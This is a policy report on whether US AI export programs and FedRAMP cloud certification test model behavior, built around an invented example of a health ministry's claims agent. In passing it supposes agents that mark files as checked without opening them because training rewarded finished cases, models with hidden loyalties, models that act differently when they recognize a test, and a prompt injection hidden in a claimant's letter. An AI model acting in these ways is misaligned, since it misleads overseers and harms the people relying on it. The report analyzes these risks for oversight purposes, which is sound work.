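# Behavioral and Alignment Requirements in the Certification of Exported AI Packages

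## What an exported AI package is and what certification involves

An AI export package is a bundle of hardware, data services, models, security measures and applications that companies offer to foreign buyers as one product. The US Commerce Department promotes these packages through the American AI Exports Program, which by November 2026 it was calling the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. That month, Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the department had picked a first group of 33 consortia, whose packages American commercial diplomats will offer abroad from a "menu".

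Certification is a formal statement that a product or organization meets published requirements, issued after an assessment against them. The issuing body can also withdraw it. Makers of radio transmitters and electrical goods have worked under certification for decades. It is much less settled how certification could cover an AI model's behavior, and what a government should ask about that behavior before it endorses a package.

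### The layers of a package

Under the American definition, given in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a package has five layers. The table lists them alongside an invented example, in which the health ministry of an allied country buys American chips for a data center in that country, an American frontier model (one of the most capable available) adapted to the national language, and an agent that handles benefit claims. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, using tools such as a database.

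| Layer | What it contains | The ministry's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | American chips in a local data center, which a cloud host runs |
| Data pipelines and labeling | Systems that collect, clean and annotate data | Past claims and medical records in a form the model can use |
| Models and systems | The trained model and the software around it | The adapted frontier model |
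| Security | Protection for the models and systems | Access controls and activity logs |
| Applications | Tools for one sector or function | The claims agent |

Salesforce's package, as Stan describes it, runs on the company's own cloud architecture, uses Informatica for data governance, and supplies agents that work with models from Salesforce or other companies. A consortium on the standing menu must cover all five layers, though a given sale may use fewer. The U.S. Department of Commerce also allows consortia to form for a single deal and supply only the layers that deal needs.

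The United Arab Emirates is the closest real counterpart to the ministry. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco, SoftBank and the local conglomerate G42, in coordination with the US government. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) later reported work on a ChatGPT for the Emirati government, tuned to the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions.

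### Who can change the model after the sale

The ministry's model can change at the hands of its developer, the cloud host, the local integrator or the ministry itself.

The developer can replace the model outright. Many customers reach a model over the internet under a fixed name, and the developer may switch that name to a new version from one day to the next. *Silent Updates* (2026) documents that DeepSeek's identifier "deepseek-chat" stood for a succession of versions, and that Google's automatic Gemini aliases follow the latest stable version. A buyer that holds its own copy of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is better protected against such changes.

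A cloud host can change a model in subtler ways, most commonly by quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and speed up answers. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), a quantized model keeps the original's name but can be less accurate, notably on cases near a decision boundary, which for the ministry might be the borderline claims. Hosts may also fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower set of examples), add safety filters, rewrite prompts or send requests to a related variant, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026). *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a mid-2024 audit in which Gao and colleagues compared Meta's Llama models, as served by nine commercial hosts, with the weights Meta had released. They found that the distribution of outputs differed at 11 of 31 endpoints.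 The audit is old, and a different distribution is not necessarily worse, but a customer would have had trouble finding out about the difference. Only one of the seven hosts in the *Silent Updates* sample disclosed the precision at which it served each model.

The local integrator is the firm that adapts the model to the country. It may fine-tune the model on local text, write its standing instructions and connect it to the ministry's databases. The American program generally does not require applicants to name such firms if they are outside the consortium. The buyer comes last, and ministry staff can reword the instructions, widen the agent's permissions, or decide that a caseworker no longer needs to read each refusal before it is sent.

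Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* that each party's responsibility should depend on its actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. On that view, a certificate covering only the developer's model would leave out much of what determines how the claims agent behaves.

### License, designation, certificate and audit

An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item, such as an advanced chip, to a given destination and user. The officials who grant it consider where the item will go and what the recipient might do with it, not how well it serves the buyer.

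In the American program, designation is the government's decision to promote a package, based on a judgment of the national interest. A designated package may get faster license review, but the International Trade Administration states that designation guarantees neither a license nor financing.

A certificate comes from a body independent of both maker and user. Anyone can look up the requirements a product had to meet to earn it, so a certificate has a definite meaning that a designation lacks.

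An audit gathers evidence and does not always lead to a certificate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want private auditors to verify leading AI developers' claims about safety and security, with deep access to non-public information. They grade such audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest level corresponds to the best current practice and relies heavily on information the company chooses to provide. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

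The ministry could have a license for its chips, a designation for its package, a security certificate for its cloud host and a favorable audit of its developer without anyone having tested whether the agent rejects valid claims written in the national language.

### How a certification scheme works

In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) describe the common parts of certification schemes. A scheme owner, which can be a regulator, purchasing agency, trade association or standards body, writes the rules and keeps them up to date. The owner also chooses the requirements, which Carnahan and Phelps advise stating in terms of performance where possible. For example, a rule for a water pipe should give the pressure it must withstand, because requiring copper of a certain gauge would shut out better materials. For an AI model,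 the equivalent choice is between setting a limit on some kind of failure and requiring a particular training method.

An assessor then tests the product or audits its maker. Because buyers have to trust the assessor, an accreditation body checks the assessor's competence and impartiality. If the evidence is sufficient, the certifier issues a certificate that states its scope and usually an expiry date.

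People who read certificates most often go wrong by misjudging their scope. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organization manages its AI work. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that a certificate under this standard does not establish that any individual AI system meets the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

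Surveillance means repeating checks after certification to see whether the product still conforms. For radio transmitters, the US communications regulator requires certifiers to take samples from the supplier or the market, test them and report each year. A holder that fails such a check can lose the certificate. Schemes also need rules on how a holder may use its certificate and on complaints and appeals. ISO/IEC's draft international standard *Conformity assessment* (2025) covers these subjects under separate headings.

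A cheaper alternative to certification is a supplier's declaration, in which the maker vouches for its own product. Carnahan and Phelps say it generally suits cases where the consequences of failure are low, or where penalties and recalls work well. StandardsPortal's *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide to American practice, recommends certification where the risks of non-compliance are high. A developer's published results from its own safety tests are closer to a supplier's declaration than to certification. An agent that decides who receives sickness benefit seems to need certification.

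### What could go wrong at the ministry

Misuse means a person uses the system to cause harm. A claimant might hide instructions in an uploaded medical letter so that the agent approves a false claim. Someone with a staff login might use the underlying model to find security flaws in the hospital network.

When the agent misbehaves, nobody intends harm. It might refuse valid claims because it misreads a regional expression, or mark files as checked without opening them because its training rewarded finished cases. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats malicious use and malfunction as two of its three main classes of risk, so neither is unique to exports.

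Foreign influence is a greater concern for an importer. The model might have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it secretly tends to serve a party other than its user and declared operator. The agent could then favor one country's drug suppliers whenever staff ask it for advice, or pass on patient data. The developer's home government might also openly order a change to the model.

The ministry may also lose the service, either because the developer retires the version the ministry relies on or because a new export restriction cuts off access. If the ministry has let its caseworkers go by then, claims will pile up.

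### Evaluations, specifications and incident reports

A certification scheme could require several kinds of evidence about these dangers, including results from evaluations, which are structured tests of a model or the system around it. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, such as find and exploit a software flaw. A propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as cheat on a task or hide a failure. Safeguards, such as trained refusals and output filters, are meant to stop a capable model from being useful for harm, and a robustness evaluation measures how much effort an attacker needs to get past them. Assessors often test robustness through red teaming, in which skilled people look for ways past the safeguards.

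The results cannot substitute for one another. A model with alarming hacking skills may refuse nearly every request to use them. Another model may be harmless even when an attacker uses it, but still tell the ministry that it has checked files it never opened.

A model specification is a developer's published statement of how its model should behave and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes the company's specification, the Model Spec, as binding wherever its models run, including in localized versions. In certification, propensity evaluations can show that an agent withheld information from a claimant, but an assessor can call that a failure only if a published rule, such as one in a model specification, forbids it.

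Incident reporting captures failures that testing missed. A serious incident is an event involving an AI system that causes, or directly leads to, grave harm as the applicable rule defines it. A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States has no standardized, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures. Exports make these gaps more serious, because a fault found in one ministry may affect every other country that bought the same package.

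### Why behavior is harder to certify than a security control

Encryption of stored records is a typical security control. Engineers specify it, and an assessor can inspect the configuration to see whether it is on. Security controls fail too, but the assessor at least has something definite to check.

The claims agent learns when to refuse a claim through training, and its code doesn't contain the rule, so the assessor has to test it on a sample of claims. Suppose the assessor runs *n* independent test claims, all valid, and the agent refuses none. If its true rate of wrongful refusal is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the upper limit on the rate at 95 percent confidence. For a thousand tests, the limit is about 0.3 percent. In a ministry with 200,000 valid claims a year, a rate that high would mean about 600 people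 wrongly refused.

Even this bound holds only if the test claims resemble the real ones. Behavior depends on the instructions, the language, the tools and the people involved, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues complain that current evaluation mostly examines the model alone, outside the setting where it will be used. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which is known as evaluation awareness. Unlike encryption, which stays on whether or not anyone is inspecting it, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so good conduct in front of an assessor is weaker evidence than it looks.

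Updates are the biggest problem for a lasting certificate. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions fail. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act's procedures presuppose an assessment at one point in time, but the Act requires a new assessment after some changes. *Update Opacity* (2026) says these include a change of intended purpose, such as a move from supporting decisions to making them. The ministry would make that change if it let its agent send out refusals unread. Systems that keep learning do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in the first one.

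*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) would replace the lasting certificate with a claim about one exact configuration, with a confidence level and an expiry date. For the ministry, the claim might be that wrongful refusals are below 0.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, for this version with these settings, until the end of March. The drawback is the cost of retesting after every change, including security fixes.

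*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) looks for a way to avoid that cost. The maker would declare in advance which behavior an update is meant to change, and the certificate would remain valid if all other behavior stayed the same. Ordinary accuracy tests cannot show that it did. An update for medical work that changes a tenth of a model's legal answers will pass them as long as the new answers are, on average, as accurate as the old ones. The paper found this pattern in its own medical and legal updates and in ten publicly available fine-tuned models. An update that improved the agent's understanding of medical terms could likewise change which claimants it refuses without changing its overall score.

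## The American AI Exports Program: what the US government checks

The American AI Exports Program examines who owns the companies behind a package, where the hardware comes from and which security measures protect the software. Its published rules do not require anyone to test how the models behave.

### From the executive order to the first 33 consortia

President Trump established the program with Executive Order 14320 on July 23, 2025. The order aims to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. According to the summary in the Federal Register, the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to call for proposals from industry-led consortia. Each proposal had to cover the full set of layers, name target countries or regions, and explain who would build, own and operate the data centers. It also had to list the federal support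 the companies wanted and comply with export controls and related rules. Successful consortia would get priority access to federal financing, which can include loans, equity investments and political risk insurance.

The Commerce Department then asked the public how it should run the program. It published a request for information with 28 questions on October 28, 2025. It later extended the comment deadline from November 28 to December 13 (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). Most questions concerned membership, foreign markets, data center ownership and federal support. None mentioned safety testing or model behavior, though a few were broad enough to invite comments on them, such as one asking what conditions beyond existing law a consortium should meet to get federal support. The only question about certification concerned the criteria for certifying foreign companies and countries as "trusted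 partners".

The department received 238 comments. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, saw a strong opportunity for the United States to strengthen its lead over China. The introduction to its comment, *American AI Exports Program* (2025), lists an "open regulatory environment" among US advantages, along with semiconductors, cloud capacity and capital markets. A heavy testing requirement would reduce the regulatory advantage, though this passage doesn't argue against testing exported models.

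The call for proposals opened on April 1, 2026 and closed on June 30. A week later, the International Trade Administration reported 78 applications in its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) and promised to review each under the criteria already published. The Commerce Department named its first 33 consortia on November 16. According to INDIA New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026), 19 companies lead these consortia, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, and several lead more than one. The lead company, called the "anchor member", must be American and have experience selling abroad. It files the proposal and deals with the government for the whole group.

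### Tests of ownership and origin

A consortium on the standing menu must cover all five layers and include the largest supplier in each layer, measured by value. A software company therefore cannot meet the hardware requirement by promising to buy servers from whichever firm is cheapest at the time.

The hardware should be at least 51 percent American by value. The International Trade Administration counts value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and related services. A package that reaches 51 percent is presumed to have enough American content. If a package falls short, officials may ask for adjustments or designate it anyway. For example, if the hardware for the health ministry's claims agent costs $100 million and $45 million of that value comes from American manufacturing, the package falls short but could still be designated.

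Under the call, US persons or entities must own and control at least 51 percent of the entity that owns a model's intellectual property, and no "country of concern" may own or control that entity. The 2026 defense authorization act lists the countries of concern, which include China. In the other layers, a company fails if such a country holds a majority stake. The model rule omits the word "majority", so a smaller stake might be enough to exclude a developer if it gives the country control.

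Under a separate rule for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the developer need not be American if an American company handles deployment, integration, fine-tuning, security and support. An American cloud provider could build a package around a French open-weight model but not around a Chinese one, even if it adapted the Chinese model extensively. The call doesn't address cases where an American company fine-tunes Chinese weights and releases the result under its own name.

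Foreign companies can also enter as "National Champion Enterprises". In exceptional cases, such a company may supply the models or the largest share of the hardware, but only in a package for its home country. If the ministry's country had a capable developer of its own, that developer's model could replace the American one.

No company from a country of concern may take part as a member, subcontractor or local implementation partner. Applicants usually don't have to name local partners outside the consortium, so officials may never hear of some firms the ban covers, and in practice the anchor member has to enforce it. In the call, applicants are also asked to disclose any hardware-layer product from a country of concern, which suggests that some Chinese components may be acceptable if officials know about them.

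These rules address model behavior only indirectly. American ownership makes it less likely that a model has a hidden loyalty to China, but the ministry can't learn from it whether the agent misreads regional expressions or reports checks it never made. Ownership also doesn't resolve the ministry's other worry about foreign influence, that the American developer or the American government might change the model in its own interest. The ownership test protects the United States against its adversaries, a concern that a foreign buyer only partly shares.

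### The four designation factors

A proposal that meets the ownership rules goes to a review of the national interest. The Secretary of Commerce decides, after consulting the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The call gives them four factors to consider:

1. compliance with the program's requirements;
2. potential to advance the goals of Executive Order 14320;
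3. national security, including export controls, the likely users and uses, cybersecurity and "other risk-mitigation considerations";
4. cybersecurity architecture and alignment with standards.

Officials do not score proposals by a formula, and no factor is necessarily decisive. There is no cap on the number of designations, so packages do not compete for places.

The fourth factor comes closest to a technical requirement. It cites two NIST publications: the Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks, and Special Publication 800-53B, which defines baseline sets of security and privacy controls. An assessor can check many such controls directly, as happens in cloud certification, but the call requires only a description of the consortium's measures and of the standards they "would comply with". Applicants don't have to submit an assessor's report. They may also use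 "comparable frameworks" suited to the target market, so a package for a country with its own security rules need not follow the American ones exactly.

Security measures can affect some of what an agent does. For example, the ministry would benefit from a filter that stops hidden instructions in a medical letter from reaching the claims agent. But an agent with excellent protection against outsiders can still refuse valid claims. Officials might be able to ask about this under the third factor, since "other risk-mitigation considerations" could cover almost anything. If they did, applicants would not have been told to expect the question, and buyers would have no way to learn the answer.

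### What officials mean by "vetted"

The call describes a menu of "vetted, full-stack AI export packages", and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page repeats the phrase. "Vetted" is fair if it means that officials have looked into the companies, their owners and their security plans. But a health minister who hears the phrase from an American diplomat could easily think that someone has also tested the product.

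The application requirements don't support that reading. Every applicant must supply eight things:

- an overview of the consortium;
- a description of the package;
- the target markets;
- the business model;
- the federal support requested;
- a statement on the national interest;
- disclosures about countries of concern;
- information on export controls.

Applicants may add letters from interested buyers, details of local partners, training plans and notes on energy or telecommunications. Neither list includes results from a capability or propensity evaluation. Applicants also do not have to submit a model specification or say whose instructions the model will follow when the developer, the integrator and the ministry disagree.

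The call does not require a consortium to tell the government or its other customers when a model causes harm. If the agent wrongly cut off sickness benefits in one country, the consortium could still sell it in another without breaking any rule of the program. The call sets no expiry date for a designation and no procedure for withdrawing one. In 2025 the department asked how it should handle changes in a consortium's membership, but the call contains no rule for such changes or for replacing the model.

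The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models and could run behavioral tests, but the call gives it no part in the review. Smith (2026), in *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*, reports that the National AI Center, which receives the proposals, plans to work with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, on evaluating AI for use by American agencies. It would be odd for the center to help evaluate a claims agent for an American agency but pass the same agent on to a foreign ministry without an evaluation.

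### Later guidance and the single-deal phase

The department's later guidance did not change these tests. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FAQs*, in the version online in October 2026, explain why an application might fail, and the reasons match the four factors in the call. Two examples concern the people and companies behind the package: a consortium that cannot affirm that it meets the ownership requirements, and a consortium member with associates under criminal investigation or indictment over export controls.

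Stan's report on the November designations describes the same five layers and the same benefits (diplomatic support, faster export reviews and referrals for financing) and mentions no new condition on the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the occasion to call the United States the global leader in "trusted SI". By then the National AI Center had become the National SI Center (International Trade Administration, *National SI Center*, 2026), but no test was added with the change of name.

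On November 30 the program opened to "on-demand" consortia, which are formed for a single deal. The April call had deferred the rules for these consortia to later notices or guidance. Neither the department's description of this route nor Stan's report mentions a behavioral test.

A behavioral test would in some ways suit single deals better. A consortium on the standing menu doesn't need a buyer when it applies, so nobody can yet test its agent on the ministry's claims, in the ministry's language, with the permissions the ministry intends to grant. When a consortium forms around a particular sale, most of those details are known. Because single deals are also narrower in scope, some of them, such as a sale of servers without a model, would not need a behavioral test.

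### What two other instruments verify

The program is one of several ways the US government attaches conditions or credentials to AI exports. In August 2026 the State Department announced the Pax Silica AI Assistance Project, named after an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. According to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026), the department wants to spend up to $50 million on a "credentialing and provenance platform" that would speed up shipments of semiconductors, AI infrastructure and critical minerals between partner countries. The project will start with a pilot involving Panama's ports and customs authorities, and may expand if the pilot goes well.

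Such a platform would certify the origin of goods, so that a customs officer could trust a shipment without a long inspection. Origin is well suited to certification because it doesn't change after the goods leave the factory. A server from a trusted supplier still comes from that supplier whatever software the ministry later runs on it, so its credential gives no information about that software.

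In a partnership deal with Qatar on November 23, 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to the country through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. The deal sets requirements for physical and remote access to the chips and includes "know your customer" rules, which require suppliers to establish who their customers are. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance for as long as the deal runs.

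| | Exports program | Pax Silica platform | Qatar partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials examine | Ownership, hardware content, security plans, national interest | Credentials and origin of goods | Access to chips and identity of customers |
| When | Before designation | During shipment | Throughout the deal |
| Status in December 2026 | 33 consortia designated | Pilot planned in Panama | Agreement announced |
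| Published test of model behavior | None | None | None |

Know-your-customer rules may prevent some misuse by letting data centers turn away criminal groups, but they cannot prevent harm from a model that misbehaves for a legitimate customer such as a hospital. The more useful lesson from Qatar is that when the government is worried enough about what happens to an export, it asks for monitoring obligations that continue after the sale, and the buyer may accept them. The exports program has no comparable obligations for the models it promotes.

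### The case for leaving behavior out

The program exists to win customers, and its supporters see it as part of a race. In *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt tied continued American leadership in AI to the country's ability to export it to allies. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* calls for a larger program to support jobs and security as well. A foreign ministry that has to wait six months for an American package to pass testing may sign with a Chinese supplier instead.

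American AI exporters face real competition from China. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. By 2026 they had about 61 percent of usage among the top models there. These figures reflect the choices of OpenRouter's users, who often consider price. A ministry that wants servers, security, support and financing from one consortium may care less about the price of each request. Still, the figures strongly suggest that foreign buyers have alternatives to American models.

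Many of them also want to keep their options open. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, names Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria as "swing states" with strong reasons to hedge between Washington and Beijing. Such countries could see American rules on model behavior as one more form of dependence. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) had already pointed to a push for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to control how AI is used and developed. The Emirati version of ChatGPT, for example, was to follow local speech restrictions. An American certifier would have to either accept those restrictions or reject what the customer had asked for.

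Another objection is cost, which burdens small firms most. Suppose an independent evaluation costs $200,000. That is 10% of a $2 million sale but only 0.01% of a $2 billion one. A small company with a good application for rural clinics might drop out, leaving buyers to choose among large companies such as Microsoft and IBM. A scheme could reduce the burden by testing a shared model once and asking the small company to test only what it had added. The company would still face some costs, because a change in instructions or tools can change how the whole agent behaves.

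The last objection is that buyers have laws of their own. A ministry in the European Union comes under the AI Act wherever its agent comes from, so it would gain little from an American test of the same requirements. The objection is weaker elsewhere, because most of the countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed lacked stable arrangements for reporting incidents. Countries with the weakest rules have the most to gain from a check by the exporter's government.

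Speed seems the strongest of these objections in principle, but the program's own record weakens it. The department planned to check each application for completeness within 14 business days and to decide within 60 calendar days after that. Applications filed on the last day should have received a decision by about September 19, unless officials asked for more information. The first designations came almost two months later. Basic propensity tests of the models could have run during that time without delaying anyone, though a full assessment of 33 packages would probably have taken longer.

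### The case for adding it

A government that recommends a product lends it credibility, even unintentionally. Under the program's terms, designation guarantees neither a license nor financing, but the terms include no warning that officials have not tested the models. Diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as vetted, and those governments have good reason to assume that the United States examined them before endorsing them.

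Governments often promote exports without testing them. American trade officials, for example, can help sell airliners abroad without testing them because the Federal Aviation Administration has already certified them. The AI exports program has no equivalent certificate to rely on, so its own review is the only official check that many buyers will hear about.

A failure would also hurt companies that had no part in it. If the claims agent wrongly refused thousands of patients, newspapers in the ministry's country would probably call it an American system, and the other consortia on the menu would lose sales too. Each company has less reason to protect the reputation it shares with the other 32 than to protect its own. Shared minimum requirements are a common answer to this sort of problem. They would also serve the program's purpose, since a country that has had a bad experience with an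 American package is more likely to try a Chinese one.

The present arrangement also gives careful developers little credit. All 33 consortia have the same status, and the designation does not show how thoroughly a developer has tested its agent. Buyers can ask for test results themselves. A large health ministry probably would, but a smaller one may not know what to ask for.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the program could end up claiming credit for deals that companies would have made anyway, while doing little to attract foreign governments. They want the administration to treat it as economic statecraft. Their argument is about strategy and does not mention product behavior, so it should not be counted as support for safety testing. It does raise the question of what a designation offers a buyer that an ordinary sale does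 not. One answer is financing. Another could be reliable evidence about how the product behaves, which a company finds hard to provide on its own because buyers have reason to doubt a seller's account of its own tests.

The program could add such a requirement without a new law, because the call allows the department to change its terms through a later notice or public guidance. The department could follow its approach to cybersecurity, where it names American standards and accepts comparable ones from the target market. For behavior, it could ask for evidence from a named set of evaluations and accept a European assessment where one exists. This would be harder than for cybersecurity, which has established standards. The department would first have to decide which tests of an AI agent's behavior are good enough.

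## Cloud security certification: FedRAMP and its European counterparts

The US government already runs a certification scheme for cloud security, with published requirements, outside assessors and a certificate it can revoke. Its AI exports program has no comparable scheme. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has checked cloud services for federal agencies since 2011. Before then, each agency vetted services itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same security requirements differently, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. Under FedRAMP, a provider goes through the process once and all agencies can use the result.

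### From application to certificate

Suppose the company that hosts the health ministry's claims agent also wants to sell its service to a benefits agency in the United States. It must first consider how sensitive the agency's data will be. FedRAMP used to classify services as low, moderate or high impact, depending on how much damage a leak or an outage could do. In May 2026 it renamed these levels Classes B, C and D, and it has since added an entry level, Class A. Medical claims would probably call for Class C. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) describes this as the most common class on FedRAMP's public marketplace.

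Under Rev5, the older of FedRAMP's two routes, each class has a control baseline, a list of security measures that the provider must have in place. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* gives the 2023 baselines as 156 controls for what is now Class B, 323 for Class C and 410 for Class D. FedRAMP revised the lists in 2026. The controls come from the same NIST catalogue that the AI exports program cites, and range from managing user accounts to penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. Unlike an exports consortium, the provider has to show an assessor that its measures work.

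The assessor is a private firm that FedRAMP recognizes and the provider hires. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the assessor must examine the security measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and may not rely on documents or screenshots alone. It must confirm that a measure exists and works as intended. For a firewall, it would find the rule in the configuration and then check that the firewall blocks the traffic. The assessment can be at most three months old when the provider applies for Class B or above, although an assessor can update an older one by reviewing what has changed.

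If FedRAMP is satisfied, it issues the certificate. The benefits agency must still decide whether to accept the remaining risk, a decision called an authorization to operate. FedRAMP's approval used to be called an authorization too. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that far too many people, inside and outside government, took this to mean that the whole federal government had accepted the risk. A preview of the rules, which FedRAMP (2026) published in May, barred agencies from adding security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate made a formal determination.

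The host then has to keep the certificate. FedRAMP long called this phase "continuous monitoring" but now prefers "ongoing certification", because many people thought monitoring meant a monthly vulnerability scan. An assessor returns every year and, on the Rev5 route, must check certain controls each time and all the others at least once every three years. The host also has to report incidents, some of them within 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

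In 2025 FedRAMP emailed cloud providers about an emergency directive from the US cybersecurity agency, but many of the messages never arrived because providers had neglected their inboxes. FedRAMP (2026) now sends test messages and makes a timely response a condition of certification.

### Cost, duration and number of services

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2024 that estimates of what a provider pays ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because agencies and providers counted different things. FedRAMP consulted on the reporting of assessment costs in January 2026, but there is still no good official average. ProPublica puts the program's own annual budget at only $10 million, the lowest in a decade, and its staff at roughly two dozen.

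FedRAMP (2025) later acknowledged that at the start of the 2025 fiscal year, final authorization took more than a year and sometimes almost two, and that only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. In June 2025 FedRAMP reported that it was taking 30 days or less from submission to authorization. This excludes the time a provider needs to build its controls and go through an assessment, which can be much longer than the review. In the first half of 2026 MeriTalk counted 502 authorized services and another 75 in progress.

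Faster reviews could mean better evidence or less scrutiny, and the number of certificates does not show which. People who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp after the staff cuts of 2025. The General Services Administration, which houses the program, replied that oversight is now stronger.

### Automated evidence under 20x

FedRAMP launched its reform, 20x, in March 2025 as a series of pilots. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened 20x to all providers, with applications for Class A from August 3, 2026 and for Classes B and C from August 31. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications in June 2027, and existing Rev5 certificates will remain valid until at least the end of 2028.

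A Rev5 provider traditionally wrote a long security plan and filled in Word and Excel templates. A 20x provider has to meet a set of "Key Security Indicators", which are short statements of an outcome, such as "Modifications to the cloud service offering are logged and monitored." The provider needs at least two automated methods of checking each indicator for Class C and at least four for Class D. FedRAMP (2026) also requires a record of the results covering at least the past six months for Class C and 18 months for Class D, though a new service can promise to build up this record later.

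For the indicator on logging, the host might run one program that checks the software on its servers against the log every hour, and another that makes a harmless change and checks whether the log records it. The results go to FedRAMP and the agencies in a machine-readable format. The application package must describe the service as the host verified it within the previous seven days.

Automated checks are an improvement on a written plan, which describes what the provider intended when the plan was written. If an engineer deletes a firewall rule, an automated check can detect the change the same day. But the provider designs the checks, and they can detect only the faults their designer anticipated. According to FedRAMP, assessors on the 20x route therefore have to examine the checking systems as well as the results.

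### How FedRAMP treats AI services

FedRAMP has tried to get AI services to agencies quickly. In August 2025 it published criteria for prioritizing them, and two weeks later it added ChatGPT to the priority list. By November 2026, Will reports, ChatGPT had a Class C certificate from the 20x pilot and Google's Gemini for Government had one for Class B. Anthropic had products going through the certification process. Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, had just become the first company to earn a Class C certificate under the full 20x rules.

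These schemes assess a chatbot like any other cloud service. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) cover such things as passwords, network traffic, backups, suppliers and staff training. None concerns whether a model's answers are true or whether it follows its instructions. Perplexity nevertheless described its Class C certification as another step in its commitment to giving public servants "accurate SI". Its search engine may well be accurate, but the certification doesn't test for that.

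A security certificate would still be useful for the claims agent. It makes a leak of medical records less likely, and good logs would help an investigator identify which software version was running when the agent refused a particular claim.

### Notice of significant changes

A significant change is a change to a certified product large enough to require notice or a new assessment. As FedRAMP described its older process, the provider and the responsible official met before such a change and agreed on how serious it was. If it was more than routine, the provider then prepared a formal request and engaged an assessor. Now the provider classifies the change itself and, in most cases, only has to notify its customers. FedRAMP (2026) promoted the new process in February as a way to give the government the latest capabilities without undue delay.

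FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the following notice periods.

| Type of change | Notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | None | Normal fixes in a regular development cycle |
| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after completion | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing agency data to new services |
| Transformative | 30 and 10 business days before, then within 5 business days after completion and again after verification | Adding an AI function that trains on agency data |
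| Change of class | New certification | Moving from Class C to Class D |

If the host gave the claims agent a new model, the benefits agency might therefore hear about it two weeks later. This is defensible from a security point of view, because the medical records stay on the same servers behind the same protections. But a new model may matter more to someone claiming sickness benefit than a move to another data center, which FedRAMP counts as transformative if it involves large amounts of agency data.

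The notice must include the reason for the change, a summary of its impact on customers and an analysis of its effect on security. A conscientious provider could mention in the summary that the new model refuses more claims, but the rules don't require it to check for this by running the old and new models on the same claims.

### The China-based engineers

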